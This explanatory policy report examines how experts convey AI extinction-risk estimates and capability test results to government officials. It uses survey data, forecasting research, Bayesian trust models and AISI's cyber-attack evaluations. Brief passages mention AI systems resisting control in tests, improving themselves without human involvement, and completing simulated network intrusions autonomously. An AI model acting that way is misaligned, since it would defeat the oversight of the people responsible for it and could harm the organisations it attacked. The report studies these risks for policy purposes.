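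The low response rate is a more serious weakness. Of the nearly 20,000 people invited, roughly 760 are known to have given a chance of at least 10%. In 2023 Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers and found most of them similar, which counts against some kinds of bias. The comparison cannot rule out that worried people were more likely to reply, because nobody knows how worried the non-respondents were. AI Impacts also thinks its sample under-represents staff at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. Other surveys have had even lower response rates. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues emailed 8,000 experts, offered each a $50 gift card for ten minutes of their time, and got 120 participants.

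### Checking a figure quoted on television

In November 2026 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, appeared on TVW, Washington State's public affairs channel. He said the median view among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if development continues.

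Scher had the source and the number right, though an official who looked up only the 2023 edition would have found 5% and might have wrongly accused him of doubling it. But he described a narrower outcome than the one the researchers were estimating, which was extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of power. A future in which people survive under the control of machines would count. AI Impacts did not ask them to divide the 10% between the two, so nobody can say how much of it applies to "kills us all". The question also had no time limit, and researchers answered it almost two years before he spoke. He could have said, accurately and in hardly more words, "Researchers who replied put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 10%".

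An official who checks the figure by asking a chatbot will very likely get 10% back. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of them fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect published polls and other training data, so a matching answer from a chatbot adds no independent support.

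### Forecasting tournaments and panels

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, had specialists and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of forecasting near-term events, exchange arguments over several months. The median specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. FRI defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The exchange did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

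The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel periodically. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on the panel's answers from May and June 2026, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimates are 1%, 5% and 10%. The same panel's median estimates therefore differ by more than a hundredfold, depending on the date and the assumed pace of progress.

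FRI has had trouble with wording too. In some questions, it asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later judge that rapid AI progress had occurred, then reported the answers as plain probabilities. A note to *Introducing LEAP* says FRI reworded the results after a critic objected. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say progress had been rapid, which is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress.

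A lower bar for "catastrophe" produces higher probabilities over shorter periods. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts who rated risks anonymously over three rounds. They gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under current policies, where examples of a catastrophe included a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says that many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, which would normally make precautions compulsory. An official could apply such a rule to these estimates, but not to the AI Impacts median, which has no time limit.

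| Who gave the figure | Figure | Event | Time limit | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, as reported by Maxwell | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | No proper safeguards |
| Median researcher, AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | 10% | Extinction or equally permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None stated |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | 10% | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 |
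| Experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for 18 of 24 risks | Over 10% | For example, a million deaths or $100 billion lost | 2030 | Business as usual |

### Why nobody can check the forecasts

When two forecasters disagree about many separate events, the outcomes soon show whose forecasts are better. Suppose one gives each of 50 unrelated events a 10% chance and the other gives each a 1% chance. The probability that none of them happens is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) on the first forecast and about 61% (0.99⁵⁰) on the second, so if none happens, the evidence favours the second forecaster by more than 100 to 1.

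Extinction gives an official only one event to watch. A 10% chance over ten years, spread evenly, is a yearly chance *h* for which (1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 0.9, so *h* is about 1.05%. A 1% chance over ten years is about 0.1% a year. After a year in which humanity survives, the official can compare how well each forecast predicted it:

0.9990 ÷ 0.9895 ≈ 1.01

A year without extinction favours the lower forecast by a ratio of only about 1.01, and a decade favours it by 0.99 ÷ 0.9, or 1.1. After that decade, an official who first thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would give the lower one a 52% chance. Humanity would have to survive for about 240 years at the same rates for the odds to reach 10 to 1 in favour of the lower forecast.

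Real forecasts are even harder to check because few people spread the risk evenly across the years. Someone who expects superintelligence in the ninth year puts nearly all the risk after it, so eight years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence against that view. Sceptics who point out that earlier warnings came to nothing therefore have a weak argument, unless those warnings gave near-certain odds of extinction by a date that has passed. Believers have no better evidence, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that extinction can follow a low estimate of the risk and survival can follow a high one.

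Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on safety at OpenAI before becoming the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof to avoid becoming like religious arguments. Her objection is strong against a bare p(doom) but weaker against the claims behind it, such as how fast AI improves or whether models resist control in tests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) notes that AI systems reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, more than a decade ahead of forecasts from 2021. FRI's panel gave a one-in-four chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031, and anyone will be able to check whether that happens. These records are some evidence of how well a forecaster understands the pace of change, but much weaker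 evidence of whether a superintelligent system would kill people.

Scientists can calculate the risk of a few unprecedented dangers. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists asked whether the blast might ignite the atmosphere. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* describes Hans Bethe's calculation that this was almost certainly impossible. Bethe could calculate this because physicists understood the reactions involved, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligent system would do.

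### Expected loss and its critics

Supporters of the extinction framing argue that governments should act even if the probability is small and uncertain, because the expected harm is so large. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as the Second World War killed. The superforecasters' 0.4% still comes to about 32 million. On this argument, it hardly matters whether the probability is 1% or 10%, because either figure would justify far more spending than AI safety now receives.

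The calculation supports taking the subject seriously, but an official choosing a policy needs to multiply the harm by how much a rule would reduce its probability. A rule that cut the chance from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million expected lives. A rule that slowed careful developers while careless ones carried on might raise the chance and lead to more deaths. None of the surveys above includes a question about how any particular law would change the risk.

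The best-known case against using these figures in policy is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that a sound probability comes from either a record of similar past events or a theory of how the event would happen, and that AI extinction has neither, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement. They doubt that skill in ordinary forecasting carries over to very rare events, where someone who says 1% and someone who says one in a million would have nearly the same record of accuracy. They add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, which an intuitive estimate does not provide. An essay in Noema accepts near-term forecasts of AI but calls planning around distant ones impractical, because the unknowns multiply with time.

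One reply is that an estimate of zero is as groundless as one of 10%, and that a minister who does nothing is relying on a low estimate without stating it. An essay in UnHerd argues that when eminent experts such as Hinton and LeCun disagree, the right response is uncertainty, and that uncertainty about whether the world is on the brink of catastrophe is itself frightening. Governments also prepare for wars and pandemics whose probabilities nobody can calculate.

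These replies work better for some policies than for others. Testing models, requiring companies to report dangerous incidents and funding safety research cost little and have other uses, so they make sense whether the chance of disaster is 0.1% or 10%. A long ban on advanced AI would sacrifice a great deal, including any medical and scientific benefits, so the case for it depends much more on the true probability. On a ban, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument. An official who supports one needs evidence about how the disaster would happen, not just an intuitive probability multiplied by the world's 8 billion people.

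A team at RAND, an American policy research organisation, asked whether AI could kill every human being by nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change, leaving aside whether it would try to. One of the team wrote in Scientific American that they did not think AI could do it with nuclear weapons, and that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not completely impossible. Officials can respond to findings like these with specific measures, such as controls on laboratories that make pathogens. But the study may miss a method the team did not think of, which is what people who fear superintelligence worry about most.

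### Whether a number helps or hurts the adviser

Security agencies have long argued about whether to give decision-makers numerical probabilities, partly because they fear that precise figures will make people overconfident. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this with national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), giving them hypothetical decisions with the chances stated in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate.

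This result is encouraging for an expert who wants to give a minister a percentage, but the experiment applies only partly to AI. The professionals were considering actions with clear risks, so caution meant not acting. With AI, people disagree about which choice is riskier. A minister who becomes more cautious after hearing "10%" might halt development, or might refuse to impose an expensive rule on such thin evidence. The readiness to seek more information applies more easily to AI, and would favour funding for testing. The finding about overconfidence should concern the experts, because a p(doom) is their own estimate.

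Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants for *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). Participants received advice about uncertain events, such as the results of sports matches, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a probability or a range. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick an adviser who gave uncertain advice than one who claimed certainty.

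By that evidence, the "nobody knows how to estimate it" in Hinton's BBC answer resembles the kind of hedge that makes people respect an adviser less, while his "10%" resembles the kind that does not. Other experiments on how the public responds to uncertainty support this. A summary on the AI Impacts blog concludes that giving uncertainty in numbers is fine when talking to the public, and that people reasonably become less confident in the number itself.

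Probabilities for sports matches are easier to accept, though, because people have seen many matches and learn the result within hours. Nobody in these experiments was told of a one-in-ten chance that everyone would die, and an adviser who says that may lose or gain trust for reasons unrelated to numbers.

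## How an extreme warning changes trust in the person who gives it

When an adviser says that AI might kill everyone, an official has to judge both how likely that is and how far to rely on the adviser. People more readily believe a claim from someone they trust, but they also use the claim to decide whether to trust the speaker. For example, a man who says that the Earth is flat usually loses his listeners' trust without changing their view of the Earth.

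*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea and compared two mathematical models of it. Both models use Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. In the simpler model, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one answers as if tossing a coin.

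### A worked example

This example adapts the simpler model by letting reliable advisers make mistakes too. The numbers are purely illustrative.

An official is 60% sure that her adviser is reliable. A reliable adviser warns 90% of the time if a danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. An unreliable adviser warns 30% of the time either way, so his warnings carry no information about whether the danger is real. Before he gives any warning, the official thinks there is a 2% chance that the danger is real.

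Imagine 10,000 such meetings. The adviser is reliable in 6,000 of them. The danger is real in 120 of those, and he warns in 108 of these. In the other 5,880 there is no real danger, but he warns by mistake in 588. Reliable advisers therefore give 696 warnings. In the remaining 4,000 meetings, unreliable advisers give 1,200 warnings, and 24 of these happen to be about a real danger.

The official has heard one of these 1,896 warnings. The danger is real in 132 of them (about 7%), and 696 (about 37%) came from a reliable adviser. So the warning has more than tripled her estimate of the danger, but it has also cut her trust in the adviser from 60% to 37%, which makes her less likely to believe the next thing he tells her.

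| Official's first estimate of the danger | How often unreliable advisers warn | Her estimate after the warning | Her trust after the warning (60% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 7% | 37% |
| 25% | 30% | 55% | 60% |
| 50% | 30% | 79% | 71% |
| 2% | 10% | 11% | 64% |
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 22% |

An official's trust in an adviser stays the same when reliable and unreliable advisers are equally likely to give the warning. If *d* is her first estimate of how likely the danger is, a reliable adviser warns with probability 0.9*d* + 0.1(1 − *d*). This equals the unreliable adviser's probability of 0.3 when *d* is 25%. The warning therefore lowers her trust in the adviser if her first estimate was below 25% and raises it if her estimate was higher.

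The last two rows of the table change how often the official thinks unreliable advisers raise alarms. If she thinks they seldom do, the adviser gains a little trust even from a warning she finds far-fetched. If she thinks false alarms about AI are common, his warning barely worries her and he loses most of his credibility. The same warning could therefore raise one official's trust in the adviser and lower another's, even if both have the same doubts about extinction.

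The lost trust also weakens the adviser's warnings on other subjects. Suppose he next warns of an unrelated danger that the official thinks is 25% likely. With her original trust in him, she would raise her estimate to 55%, but with her trust down to 37%, she would raise it only to 43%.

Agreement among advisers can restore some of the lost trust. If two more advisers, whom she also thinks 60% likely to be reliable, independently give the extinction warning, her estimate of the danger rises to about 50% and her trust in the first adviser recovers to about 58%. This is why people collect signatures on public statements, though signatories who follow one another, as some did in 2023, add less evidence.

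### Experiments on trust in speakers

Collins and colleagues asked 131 people, recruited mainly through a Swedish university, to rate a speaker's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading something he said. Expected claims raised the rating by about 0.45 points, and unexpected claims lowered it by about 1.12. In a repeat with 79 people recruited online, expected claims raised the rating by a similar amount, but unexpected claims lowered it by only about 0.2, too little to distinguish from no change. The two studies therefore give some evidence that surprising claims reduce trust, but stronger evidence that unsurprising ones increase it.

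Participants also believed some claims less after hearing them from an unreliable speaker, which the simpler model does not predict. The second model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, allows for this because a listener can take a source's claim as evidence against it. In one example, a drug addict recommended Valium for a cough, so some participants may have reacted to his motive more than to his general unreliability. An official who regards an AI company's warnings as advertising might also react to the motive, and worry less after hearing one.

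In a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked people to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change. Among people who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by about a quarter of a point. As agreement rose, these people rated the scientists as more skilled but also more biased.

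When agreement went from 97% to 99%, belief fell for 54% of participants. Some of this is probably noise, because two extra points should hardly change anyone's answer and about half of small random changes are downward. But near-unanimity evidently did not impress everyone. A paragraph on the history of climate science raised belief by about 2.4 points on a 100-point scale. This gain is small, but it suggests that advisers can earn some trust by explaining the basis for their field's claims.

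### Four ways to lose an official's trust

A speaker who profits from AI may have a reason to warn about it whether or not the danger is real. In the worked example, an official who suspects this raises her estimate of how often unreliable advisers give warnings. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026) linked warnings like his to a push for new regulations. Some lawmakers also asked about motive that month, and critics had made a similar charge against the 2023 statement.

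Critics would find it hard to describe Coxon's resignation as publicity for Anthropic, because he was accusing the company of recklessness. A warning can still advertise a product when the speaker dislikes the company, however. Sceptics can have interests too. The Washington Post urged "a certain skepticism" about the warnings in an editorial, and The Week's *Will AI end humanity?* noted that the newspaper's owner, Jeff Bezos, had cofounded an AI company in 2025. An official who suspects a motive can look for evidence from someone without one, and advisers can help by declaring their interests before anyone asks.

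People also lose trust in someone whose predictions seem to fail. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but withheld the full version over concerns about malicious use. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The episode became a standing joke about companies that call their products too dangerous to release. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause can look similar in hindsight, because companies did not pause and no catastrophe followed.

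Officials may remember OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 and the 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" as false alarms, though neither was really a failed forecast. OpenAI said misuse was possible and delayed releasing the full model for nine months while it looked for signs of it, which is a sensible way to treat an uncertain risk. The letter asked for a pause of at least six months and did not predict a disaster in that time. Even a perfectly calibrated adviser who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by a certain date will seem wrong nine times out of ten. The adviser can limit the loss of trust by saying beforehand what he expects to see by then if he is right, and by admitting it if those things do not happen.

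Officials also compare the warning with what the speaker does and asks for. If researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI think AI might kill everyone, an obvious question is why the companies keep building it. Ian Prasad Philbrick of Slate, as quoted by The Week, wrote that some developers had "talked themselves into continuing to work" because they thought less conscientious rivals would otherwise be the only ones developing AI. He called this a "one-way ratchet toward greater AI risk". An official who hears of a 10% chance of extinction and then a request for voluntary transparency could reasonably conclude that the speaker does not believe the estimate.

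The companies' reasoning about rivals may be sincere, since a company that stopped alone might achieve little. But a company that believes this reasoning should want rules that also bind its rivals. An official can test a company's sincerity by asking which binding limits it would accept.

A remedy can also seem too large. The expert whose warning drew laughter at the White House briefing in March 2023 wanted an indefinite pause. That remedy fit the expert's own view of the danger, but an official who puts the danger at 2% will find it absurd. An adviser can avoid some of this by proposing steps that make sense at the official's estimate and naming the test result that would justify stronger ones.

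Calling someone a "doomer", a person who expects AI to end in catastrophe, discredits them before anyone looks at their reasons. In August 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because the leading companies' models were performing about equally well. At most, this was evidence against one prediction, that a single self-improving system would quickly leave all others behind. Many people who fear extinction do not rely on that prediction, but they are called doomers too.

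In the worked example's terms, a "doomer" is someone who would warn whatever the evidence, so the official learns nothing from his warning. The best defence against this label is a record of not warning. Hubinger, for instance, gave his 10% estimate while describing current risks as low. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites a 2023 finding by Hendriks, Janssen and Jucks that people tend to credit scientists with more expertise when the scientists present both sides of an argument. People who reject the extinction scenario may support some of the same laws. Thomas Claburn of The Register found Hubinger's and Coxon's concerns "unpersuasive" but wanted laws to jail executives whose models do harm.

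### Fear and the belief that something can be done

An official can trust an adviser completely and still not act on a warning. Psychologists use the term *fear appeals* for messages meant to frighten people into changing their behaviour. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles with a total of 27,372 participants. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This is a modest effect, meaning that the average person who received a fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of those who did not.

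Fear appeals had a larger effect when the message included an *efficacy statement*, which assures people that they can take the recommended action or that it will work. The effect was also larger when the message described the harm as severe and the audience as personally at risk, and when it recommended doing something once rather than repeatedly. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, even when the message offered no solution. Earlier meta-analyses had disagreed, and one had found negative effects.

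The extended parallel process model, which *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) summarises, is a common explanation for why efficacy matters. People who feel threatened try to control the danger if they believe they can do something about it. If they feel helpless, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message. A minister who hears that superintelligence could kill everyone, and that other countries will build it whatever Britain does, is in this helpless position. She may decide that the adviser is exaggerating, because she finds the alternative unbearable.

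Attitudes are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024), a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Similarly, a warning about AI may lead a minister to make a worried speech but not to fund a regulator.

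Research on fear appeals mostly concerns people deciding about their own health, often with a proven remedy available. Loss of control of AI has no proven remedy, and an official needs colleagues, money and sometimes other governments before she can act. A credible remedy therefore probably matters more for officials than for patients. The studies also measured persuasion, not trust in the speaker, so a fear appeal that persuaded people may still have made the speaker less credible.

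### What climate warnings did

Climate change is a closer comparison, because individuals cannot solve it alone and its worst effects lie in the future. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) argued that dire predictions threaten people's belief that the world is just and stable, and that some people protect this belief by doubting the science.

The first experiment involved 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. Half read a news article about global warming that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and half read a version that ended with possible solutions, such as technology to cut carbon emissions. Those who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming, according to the association's *Global Warming Warnings Can Backfire*.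 In the second experiment, described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences and then watched a frightening video. Those whose sentences encouraged them to see the world as just became more sceptical about global warming after the video.

The samples were very small for such an influential result. ThinkProgress' *Why science-based dire warnings are an essential part of good climate messaging* also objected that the most effective message in the study combined the dire risk with solutions, so the experiment did not support leaving the risk out. Feinberg and Willer later agreed that the samples were too small. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), which they wrote with two others, called the original studies underpowered, meaning too small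 to give dependable results, and proposed replications with 6,860 people. It also described the 2011 finding more narrowly than most people who cite it do. Dire messages had increased scepticism only when they offered no solution, and only among people with a strong belief in a just world.

Larger experiments have given mixed results. Nearly 250 researchers tested climate messages on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, according to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). Dire messages made people 12% more willing to share climate information but reduced support for climate policy among sceptics. Two of the researchers concluded, in an article quoted by Resilience, that doom and gloom can "induce helplessness" and also "motivate people to spread the word". *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance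 or challenge system justification increase motivation* (2025) reported some evidence that gloomy messages made people more willing to put effort into helping the climate.

In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and measured actions closer to politics. The most consistently effective message described successful climate campaigns and the good feelings that come from taking part. It raised public advocacy, such as joining a group or committing to attend a march, by 10 percentage points, and political advocacy by 6 points. A message that paired fear with solutions had smaller effects. The best message for getting people to write to their representatives presented protecting the environment as patriotic. Based on the reported odds, it would raise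 the share who wrote from 41% to about 47%. The researchers could not tell whether these effects lasted, because only a quarter of participants answered a follow-up survey two weeks later.

These results partly match the worked example, in which an extinction warning loses the most trust among officials who think extinction very unlikely. In the experiments, a dire message spread widely but lost support among people who already doubted climate change. The comparison is limited because Americans had argued about climate change along party lines for decades before the experiments, while opinions about AI may still be easier to change.

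### The case for candour

An expert who privately expects catastrophe might therefore be tempted to talk to officials only about milder dangers. In the worked example, if the adviser says nothing about a danger that the official thinks is 2% likely, her trust in him rises from 60% to about 65%, and her estimate of the danger falls below 1%. If he believes the danger is real, he has gained credibility by leaving her worse informed.

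Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2025 essay that people who work on AI policy should say what they believe about the danger. He thought that listeners take a concern more seriously when the speaker does not seem ashamed of it. There is also a democratic argument for candor, since officials make decisions on behalf of millions of people, and an adviser who hides his real opinion because he thinks officials will take it badly has made part of the decision for them.

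The practical argument for candor is that private opinions of this kind become public when staff resign, colleagues talk or researchers survey them. In September 2026 Coxon wrote on X that workers at the big AI companies "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Outsiders cannot easily check how many of his former colleagues believe this. But an official who had heard only about fraud and hacking from those companies would have good reason to wonder what else they had left out.

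An implausible warning makes an official doubt her adviser's judgement, though later evidence may show that he was right. If she discovers that he has been concealing his fears, she doubts his honesty and has to reconsider everything he has told her, including his reassurances. Suppose she thinks a danger is 25% likely and he says nothing about it. If she were certain that he would warn her about 90% of real dangers, his silence would lower her estimate to about 4%. If she learns that he plays down his fears so often that he warns of only 40% of real dangers, the same silence lowers it only to about 18%. She will also be less reassured when he later tells her truthfully that a model is safe.

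Experts who hold back warnings also reduce trust in colleagues who speak plainly. The official in the earlier example is 60% sure that her adviser is reliable and thinks the danger is as likely to be real as not. His warning would normally raise her trust to 71%. If she believes that reliable advisers usually keep such fears to themselves and warn of only 40% of real dangers, the same warning lowers her trust to about 56%, because she now expects unreliable advisers to warn more often than reliable ones. The 2023 statement was partly an attempt to break this kind of silence.

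There are reasonable objections to this argument. Sincere belief does not make a forecast accurate, and the Post's editorial was right that people who build AI have no "special knowledge of what machines that do not yet exist will someday become". An official who learns that an adviser fears extinction learns mostly about the adviser and only a little about the likelihood of extinction. Candour also still lowers the sceptical official's trust, to 37%. And an adviser can choose what to emphasise without hiding anything. A government tester who reports on a hacking test has no duty to add her personal p(doom), provided that she answers honestly if a minister asks.

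The duty to be candid is stronger for people whose job is to advise on the long-term danger, or who run a company that may be creating it. They can be candid without being dramatic if they present their estimated probability of extinction as a personal judgement and say what would change it.

He can also warn the official about dangers she already takes seriously. If he warns her about an unrelated danger that she thinks is 50% likely, as well as the extinction risk that she puts at 2%, her trust ends at about 49% instead of 37%, and her estimate of the extinction risk ends at about 9% instead of 7%. The order of the warnings doesn't change these figures, but it probably matters in a real meeting, because an official who has stopped listening after the first warning will not hear the second.

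## Warnings built on measured capabilities

Hacking is a common subject of capability-based warnings because officials already worry about it. In the spring of 2026, AISI published test results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The results contained everything a good capability-based warning needs, but they were out of date within weeks.

### The parts of the message

Someone briefing a minister at the end of May 2026 could have put the results like this:

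In April the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10 in May. With only ten attempts each, the true success rates could be much higher or lower. Nobody was defending the network, so the tests do not show whether the model could break into a well-defended organisation. The results are still a reason to find out this year which public bodies have weak defences.

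This message has seven parts, and each gives the minister something to ask or do.

| Part | In this message | What the minister can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Named system | Claude Mythos Preview, in two versions | Ask who can use it and whether rival models match it |
| Test | A 32-step simulated attack on a company network | Ask how closely the network resembles a hospital's |
| Result | 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 | Compare it with older models and with the next one |
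| Human comparison | About 20 hours of work | Judge how much labour an attacker would save |
| Uncertainty | Only ten attempts for each version | Ask for more runs before making an expensive decision |
| What the result does not show | Success against active defenders | Avoid telling the public that every network is exposed |
| Decision it bears on | Which public bodies to check first | Give someone the job and a deadline |

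A warning has to identify the version of a model as well as its name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the May results for Mythos Preview, which came from a newer version with the same name. AISI noted that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of a model, so a minister who asks whether "Mythos Preview" can do something needs to know which version the answer refers to.

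A result of 3 in 10 is also more worrying than it sounds. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, and AISI did not penalise the model for actions that would set off alarms. The average attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

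The uncertainty matters most when comparing the two versions. At the 95% confidence level, three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with about 26% to 88%. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, luck alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 26% of the time. The results therefore don't show that the model became twice as good in a month, though other evidence suggests that it improved. In April the model could not finish a second simulation, which focused on systems that run industrial machinery, and in May the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

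### What the extinction sentence offers instead

The one-sentence statement of 2023 contains only two of the seven parts, a named danger and a very general request. A minister who receives it can put AI on the agenda of a summit or set up a permanent body to study it, as Rishi Sunak did. But a security agency could not use the statement to decide which hospitals to visit first, and the minister has no way to tell later whether her actions reduced the risk.

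Capability-based warnings can make the problem look too narrow. A minister who hears only about Mythos Preview and the 32 steps could reasonably treat AI as a form of cybercrime and leave it to the officials who handle that. She would have no reason, from the message alone, to ask whether people will be able to control much more capable systems. Capability-based warnings also need constant updating, while the one-sentence extinction warning that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023 has needed no changes as of 2026.

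### How the British government uses test results

Britain built AISI to produce evidence of this kind. The institute describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and it studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the work as "evidence, not speculation". Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, said its job was to "cut through speculation with rigorous science".

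A test result can lead to official advice very quickly. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh of the NCSC responded with instructions for organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine, these included disconnecting systems that do not need the internet, taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them, and making sure that critical services can continue while staff isolate a compromised machine. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new but said that the urgency was.

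Governments without a testing institute can rely on Bengio's International AI Safety Report. The 2026 edition, published in February, collects test results from many sources and evidence of real harm, and leaves the choice of policy to governments. It also warns that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how it will behave in use. The report is therefore a useful check on any single impressive result, though because it is annual, it will always lag behind the newest models.

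Andy Burnham drew on several kinds of evidence when he spoke to the Liaison Committee on 30 November. He had already seen the Zero Energy findings, which AISI published the next day, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. He also told the MPs, as quoted by LBC, that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined.

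Reports in November ran at more than six times their recent monthly average. This ratio doesn't show how many attacks there were, because seven reports after six months with one each would also fit. Organisations may also have become readier to report attacks or to blame AI for them. Still, the count is at least a rough sign of what attackers are doing, whereas AISI's tests measure what models can do when someone removes their safeguards.

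Burnham's most serious claim, that AI might soon improve itself without human involvement, was not based on a test result of this kind. It came from the letter signed by AISI's directors, which is a judgement about where current trends lead. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes another passage of the letter, in which the directors wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham told the MPs that it was not "all doom" and he did not want to be alarmist. AISI's years of testing probably made him readier to accept its opinion on a question it could not test. If so, measured results helped a warning about loss of control reach the head of a government.

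Some money and orders accompanied the warning. 10 Downing Street said the Budget had provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This funded decision counts as action, but it came before the letter and so cannot be a response to it. Burnham also ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The more obvious reason for that order is the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, since the department had taken services offline and MPs were asking about it.

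Having a testing institute does not by itself make a government cautious. The United States has one too, with a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. President Trump has still dismissed the need for international guardrails.

AISI also depends on companies to let it test their models before release. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. OpenAI did let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release that autumn, so the reports did not hold for every model. But if companies choose which models to submit, ministers could miss the most dangerous one.

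### Results that go out of date

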